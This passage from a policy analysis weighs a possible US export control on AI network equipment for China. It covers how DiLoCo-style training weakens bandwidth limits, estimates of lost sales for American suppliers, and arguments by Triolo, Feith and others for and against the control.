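Some training methods also reduce the need for fast links. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of accelerators trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing the accumulated changes, instead of exchanging gradients after every step. In tests on small models, DiLoCo with eight groups performed about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The American start-up Prime Intellect used a related method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across several continents.

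If the same 70-billion-parameter model took 20 seconds per step and the groups exchanged data every 500 steps, they would work for 10,000 seconds between exchanges. Even over a 4 Gb/s link, a hundredth of the usual speed, each exchange would take 560 seconds, adding less than 6% to the training time. China Telecom could use such a method to train one model on three clusters connected only by low-bandwidth links.

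The method doesn't remove the traffic inside each group, where tensor and expert parallelism still need fast connections. Large models may also lose some quality if their copies drift too far apart between exchanges. But the method weakens a control that mainly makes very large clusters more expensive.

### The cost to American companies and their allies

The lost sales can be roughly estimated from the same network design, which needs about 2,340 switch chips of 51.2T and 100,000 network cards of 400 Gb/s for every 100,000 accelerators. At assumed prices of $10,000 per chip and $1,500 per card, American suppliers would lose about $23 million in chip sales and $150 million in card sales per 100,000 accelerators. If Chinese companies other than Huawei connected a million accelerators a year with imported parts, the loss would be about $1.7 billion a year.

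Nvidia alone had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so the industry could bear the estimated loss. Most of the loss would come from network cards, which China can probably replace sooner than switch chips. The estimate leaves out chips for ordinary cloud services and telecoms networks, which could add a great deal to Broadcom's losses. Contract manufacturers in Taiwan and elsewhere would also lose work.

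Chinese retaliation might do more harm than the lost sales, especially if it affected optical modules or the materials for their lasers. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that Beijing's licensing of rare earths has already turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. Washington would take a considerable risk if it cut off network chips while US data centres still needed Chinese optics.

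### The case for a control

A control on network equipment could make it harder to use accelerators that existing rules have failed to keep out of China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. If these were all H100s in large clusters, they would need 660,000 fast network cards and about 15,500 switches with 51.2T chips. Today a Chinese operator can buy most of that equipment legally. Under a control, it would have to smuggle the equipment too, build the network from slower parts or keep its clusters smaller.

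*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls are based on the assumption that buyers can be stopped from combining many weaker chips, but the controls do not themselves provide a way to stop them. Restricting the equipment that connects the chips would address this problem more directly than another limit on the chips. It would also affect Chinese accelerators from companies that lack their own switches.

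A US control imposed now would also cut off American switch chips when Chinese replacements are hardest to make, because many Chinese designers have just lost access to TSMC's advanced processes. Allies would be less able to replace American supply than they are with chipmaking machines, because American companies design most of the fastest switch chips on the open market.

Singleton argues that Congress should judge export controls by whether they create "strategic friction" for Beijing and give the US more time. Even an imperfect control would meet that standard if it delayed new clusters by three months, though the delay would mostly happen once, since operators would design later clusters around the parts they could get.

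### The case against a control

A halt to US exports would give Chinese network chip makers the customers they now lack. H3C, Ruijie and the cloud companies have had little commercial reason to risk a large cluster on an unproven domestic chip while Broadcom's chips are better and legal to buy. Without Broadcom, they would have to help Centec and other domestic chip makers find faults and improve their software. The new sales could then help pay for the development of faster chips.

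Triolo argues that export controls in general have accelerated Chinese investment in alternatives while reducing the market share and research budgets of American companies. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* raises similar doubts about extending controls beyond physical chips, and adds concerns about smuggling and uneven enforcement by allies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories adapt to hardware limits by making their models more efficient, as DeepSeek did.

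Feith argues that export controls do not drive China to develop successful replacements. He says China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, and still struggles with advanced AI chips. Beijing's 80% target for domestic technology in state data centres supports his view that China wants self-reliance whatever Washington does. James (2026) reports in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that limited chip production could delay that plan.

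The disagreement partly depends on what is holding Chinese network companies back. If it is manufacturing, a halt would cause a real shortage, and extra orders would not help much. If it is a lack of customers willing to test their products, a halt would solve that problem. Manufacturing was the obstacle in Feith's examples of successful controls, extreme-ultraviolet lithography and AI accelerators. It probably also limits Chinese companies in 51.2T switch chips. The lack of willing customers may matter more in network cards and 25.6T chips, where Chinese companies already have working products.
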